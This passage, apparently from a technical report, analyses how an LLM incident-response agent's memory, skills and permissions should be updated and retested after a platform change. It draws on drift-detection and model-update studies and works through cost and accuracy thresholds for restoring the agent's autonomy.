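where F(x) is the share of cases with a value of x or less. With n cases in each sample, the 5% threshold is about 1.36 × √(2/n). For 20,000 jobs a day, a gap of 1.4 percentage points is enough to trigger an alarm, even if it has no practical effect. For 40 incidents a month, the gap has to reach about 30 points. The shop would therefore get too many alarms if it ran the test on raw telemetry and too few if it ran it on incidents.

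Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues tested McUDI on the Google job and Backblaze disk data. They counted a drift as harmful if the model's error rate differed significantly between the old period and the new one.

| | Disk failures | Job failures |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful drifts that McUDI detected | 69% | 82% |
| Harmless periods with no alarm | 44% | 1% |
| Average number of retrainings | 23.4 of 25 | 12.5 of 14 |
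| AUC without retraining | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| AUC with retraining after an alarm | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| AUC with retraining every period | 0.91 | 0.87 |

(The paper calls the first row "specificity" and the second "sensitivity", the reverse of normal usage.)

These results are weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. McUDI kept the AUC close to that of constant retraining mainly because it triggered retraining almost every time. It reduced the number of labels needed by only 6% for disks (about 260,000 labels) and 9% for jobs (about 30,000). The first two rows average 57% for disks and 42% for jobs, while a detector that always raised an alarm would average 50%.

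McUDI can raise an alarm over a harmless shift, such as new traffic from the shop's mobile app, and miss a change in P(y|x) that leaves the inputs looking normal, such as a reversed priority scale. It also chooses inputs by their importance to the old model, so it can overlook ones that have since become useful. Login timeouts didn't help diagnose a full pool before the proxy was added, so McUDI would leave them out, although they are now one of the best clues.

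The shop can still use such a detector to prompt an inexpensive replay, but it should not skip a planned test because the detector has not raised an alarm.

### Retraining, ensembles and stored models

Once something has changed, a company has to choose how to update. *On the Model Update Strategies* compared the main options for conventional models on three datasets: 28 days of Google jobs, three years of Backblaze disks, and eight weeks of jobs on Alibaba's graphics processors. The researchers trained each model on the first half of the data and tested it on the second, period by period. The results are now mostly of historical interest, but they show what the options trade off. The table gives AUC for random forests, with the number of updates in brackets:

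| Strategy | Google jobs | Backblaze disks | Alibaba jobs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Never update | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Retrain every period | 0.97 (13) | 0.90 (17) | 0.75 (3) |
| Retrain after a DDM alarm | 0.97 (3) | 0.90 (3) | 0.73 (1) |
| Ensemble weighted by recent accuracy | 0.96 (13) | 0.88 (17) | 0.80 (3) |
| Online learning | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The ensemble trains a small model on data from each period and gives more weight to the models that did well on the latest data. Online learning adjusts one model as new cases arrive. Both did well on some datasets and badly on others.

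Retraining after a DDM alarm was the most efficient choice. On the disk data, three retrainings gave the same AUC as 17. But DDM requires the true outcomes for every period, so it reduces retraining and deployment work but not labelling.

Speed matters too. The best score on the disk data, 0.91, came from an online ensemble that needed more than 17 hours to make its predictions, while the retrained random forest needed about four minutes.

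The study overstates the cost of computing. It puts the average training cost of periodic retraining on the Google data at $8,069, which is 16,011 seconds multiplied by the hourly price of computing, $0.504. The correct figure is about $2.24. For models of this size, confirming outcomes and checking the new model probably cost far more than training it.

Retraining normally replaces the old model, which may be wasteful. In *Can We Recycle Our Old Models?*, Lyu and three co-authors kept every old version and tested several rules for choosing which one to use in the next period, with the same datasets and four types of model. An ideal selection rule, given the answers in advance, beat the newest model for three of the four types on the Google data and for all four on the disk data, so the newest version was often not the best available.

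The simplest practical rule is to pick the model version that did best on the latest period with known outcomes. This rule beat periodic retraining for two model types on the Google data, and a slightly revised form of it beat retraining for two model types on the disk data. Picking the most confident version beat retraining for two model types on the Google data but for none on the disk data. No rule beat retraining on the Alibaba data, which had only four test periods.

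An on-call team can apply the same idea by storing dated copies of the agent's memory, skills and instructions. If the shop rolls back the proxy, the team can restore the 2025 copy.

### Updating the agent's experience

The right update for a language-model agent depends on where it stores what it learned from past incidents. The costs and times below are rough estimates for a company like the shop.

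| Experience | Update | Cost | Speed | Risk of losing experience that still holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident records | Expire after a set time | Almost none | Automatic | High, because age is a poor guide |
| Incident records | Weight the search towards recent incidents | One setting to tune | Next search | High for rare faults |
| Memory files | Correct an entry and everything derived from it | A few model calls and a review | Minutes | Low if the old version remains available |
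| Skills | Tie each to a tool version and recheck it after a release | A list of assumptions for each skill | Hours | Low, unless nobody does the recheck |
| Instructions | Rewrite the affected passages | An engineer's time | Hours to days | Moderate |
| Weights | Fine-tune again | Many confirmed incidents and a full retest | Days to weeks | High, because training can change unrelated answers |

#### Incident records

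Most stores of past successes have no way to expire old entries. According to *Invalidation Contracts for Cross-Episode Agent Memory* (2026), existing systems decide whether an entry is valid when they write it, and nothing later indicates when it stops being valid. *PLACEMEM* (2026) proposes giving each entry a validity period, after which the system blocks its reuse. This suits facts with a known end, such as a temporary workaround. Most platform changes can't be dated in advance, so a condition such as "valid while the payment service has its own pool" is more useful.

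Weighting a search towards recent incidents is gentler than deleting old ones, but the weights can still decay too fast. If t is in days, Chen and colleagues' factor of e^(−0.3t) halves an incident's weight every 2.3 days. Even with a half-life of 90 days, a year-old record keeps only 6% of its weight, so the agent might overlook last year's expired-certificate incident when another certificate expires. The shop could instead reduce a record's weight when a relevant part of the platform changes. Adding the proxy would then lower the weight of pool incidents but not certificate incidents.

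#### Memory files

Correcting one entry is often not enough, because the agent may have drawn other conclusions from it. If the shop corrects the entry "only the payment service uses the pool", the note "a restart affects nobody else" should be rechecked too. *PACMI* (2026) describes a memory that keeps its history and stores these dependencies as a graph, so that new evidence about one entry changes the status of the entries that depend on it. The test cases are small, each with one new piece of evidence and six earlier memories.

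An agent that updates its memory can lose a rule that still holds for an older release, which *EvoArena* (Xu et al.) calls "state collapse". Keeping the memory's history helps prevent this. EvoMem, the paper's memory system, uses the latest memory by default and looks up earlier versions only when a question depends on them.

An agent may also ignore a correct update. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the retrieved records included the latest correct value in 55 difficult test episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30. *STALE* (2026) likewise found, across 400 scenarios, that an agent can recognise that a memory is outdated and still not act on the new one. Settling the conflict when writing to memory improved the results substantially. The shop should therefore replay incidents after an update, as well as checking that the file is correct.

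#### Skills and instructions

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes version tracking for stored tool use as essential but rare. A label alone is unlikely to be enough, since version labels on memory files did little in *Experience Rot*. *EA-Graph* (2026), which is about coding agents, links each remembered claim to the code that verified it. When that evidence is out of date, it withdraws the claim instead of leaving the agent to judge. This is safer, but it can withdraw claims that are still true, so someone has to verify them again.

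*Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) treats an update as an editing task in which the agent receives the official changes in a software release and must revise the affected skills and preserve the rest. *SkillOps* (2026) instead maintains the whole library using fixed rules, with almost no model calls. It helped agents that rely heavily on retrieving skills, but it could conflict with agents that repair their skills during a task.

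Whoever rewrites a skill needs to know exactly which assumption failed. A language model repaired the skill in one round in 78% of cases when SkillGuard identified the failed assumption, compared with 10% when the model was told only that the skill was out of date. For simple substitutions, the check on these repairs confirmed only that the new value had replaced the old one, so a repair could pass and still be wrong.

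An engineer should review the agent's rewrites. Jiang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which carefully prepared skills raised agents' success rates by 16.2 percentage points, while skills the agents wrote for themselves lowered success rates by 1.3 points.

#### Model weights

Fine-tuning the agent again is the hardest update to justify after a single platform change, because the shop would first need to collect enough confirmed incidents from the new platform. It makes more sense after many small changes have accumulated. The shop should keep the old weights in case the new ones do worse on the kinds of incident that haven't changed.

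### Checking at the time of use

An agent can check the relevant part of its experience each time it acts, instead of trying to keep all of it current. It reads the current interface or configuration before acting, then reads back the result. *Experience Rot* (Xu et al.) found that reading back corrected most mistakes but more than doubled the number of model calls.

The extra cost is worthwhile if it is smaller than the damage the check is likely to prevent:

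c < q × r × d

Here c is the loss from making the check, q is the probability that the old response is now wrong, r is the share of wrong actions the check would prevent, and d is the loss from one wrong action. Suppose the checkout agent takes 2 minutes to find out which services are using the pool, this prevents 90% of wrong restarts, and each wrong restart adds 70 minutes of work, as before. The check is worth making if q is above 2 / (0.9 × 70), or about 3%. During an outage, those 2 minutes also keep customers waiting. If each minute of delay is as bad as losing five minutes of an engineer's time, the threshold rises to 16%.

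Because reading back comes too late for a restart that interrupts logins, the agent should check the pool's users before restarting anything.

The check also has to use a signal from outside the agent's memory. *Invalidation Contracts* notes that reviewing stored entries works when there is an external signal, such as a test or a tool's response, and attributes the gain to that signal. Asking the agent whether it still trusts its entries therefore can't replace an external check.

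An agent with little time can't check every memory entry. In the tests of *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), an inherited memory looks the same whether or not a later record has replaced it, so the agent can't tell from the memory which entry to check. The team running the agent can help by marking entries whose assumptions a recent release has affected, so that the agent checks those first.

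Checking doesn't remove the need to update. If rewriting a skill takes an hour and each check takes 2 minutes, the rewrite makes up for the time it took once it has saved 30 checks. For actions that could do serious damage, the shop should keep the check even after the rewrite, because the next platform change may go unlisted.

### When to narrow the agent's permissions

Some practitioners would not let an agent change anything during an incident. In the question-and-answer article *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'* (Salter, 2026), Beth Adele Long of Adaptive Capacity Labs recommends read-only access, because any access powerful enough to be useful is also likely to be dangerous. This is an experienced practitioner's judgement, not a measurement. Read-only access would also prevent repairs like those the checkout agent made independently on the old platform, which saved engineers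 560 minutes a month.

A narrower rule is to withdraw permission only for the actions that a platform change may have affected, and only until a retest passes. The shop needs at least 70% accuracy for independent repairs to pay. When the pool is full, restarting the payment service was right in 80% of cases before the proxy and would be right in 20% if the change has broken the response. If q is again the probability that the response is now wrong in this way, the expected accuracy is

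0.80 × (1 − q) + 0.20 × q

which falls below 70% when q exceeds about 17%. The shop should therefore require approval for these restarts if it sees more than a one-in-six chance that the release broke the response. A release that lets other services use the pool easily meets that standard, but a new colour scheme on the dashboard doesn't. The agent can meanwhile go on renewing certificates by itself.

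To restore the permission, the shop needs evidence that the updated agent is right more than 70% of the time. If its accuracy were exactly 70%, it would get nine out of nine cases right with a probability of 0.7⁹, or about 4%. A perfect score on nine cases is therefore reasonable evidence, and so is a score with one mistake in 14 cases or two in 19. The tester has to choose the number of cases beforehand, since an agent that can keep trying will eventually pass by luck.

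The test cases should be different incidents that nobody used to write the update, not repeated runs of one incident. They should include cases where an action does harm, such as a restart that interrupts logins. The tester must also rerun the unchanged incidents to check whether the update removed experience that still holds.

The table applies these rules to the checkout agent. "The pass standard" means 9 of 9, 13 of 14 or 17 of 19 new cases, with the number of cases chosen in advance.

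| Result of the replay | Likely explanation | Action | Evidence needed to restore autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores and confidence are about the same as before | The change did not affect the agent | Keep the experience and record the test date | The pass standard for any permission withdrawn as a precaution |
| The agent fails full-pool incidents, but does better on them without its experience | Its experience of the pool is out of date | Correct the records, memory file and skill for the pool; require approval for restarts | The pass standard on full-pool incidents, and no loss on certificate incidents |
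| It fails full-pool incidents with or without its experience | The new platform is harder to diagnose, or the agent can't see the proxy | Give it the proxy's telemetry and tools; require approval for repairs | The pass standard with the new tools |
| It names the right cause, but its restart interrupts logins | The diagnosis still holds and the repair does not | Replace the restart with a gradual rollback; withdraw permission to restart | The pass standard in live test copies, with no harm to other services |
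| It is overconfident, but its most confident answers are reliable | Its confidence no longer matches its accuracy | Raise the confidence threshold | At least 70% accuracy above the threshold, on incidents not used to choose it |
| It fails every kind of incident, including certificates | The model, the provider's software, the grader or the test software has changed | Run the fixed recordings without experience before editing any memory; require approval for all repairs | The cause found and corrected, and the recordings back to their usual scores |
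| After an update, it does better on full-pool incidents and worse on certificates | The update removed experience that still holds | Restore the earlier version and make a smaller correction; require approval for certificate repairs | The pass standard on both kinds of incident |
| There are too few cases to tell | The test is too small | Inject more faults into a test copy; require approval for affected actions | The pass standard once there are enough cases |
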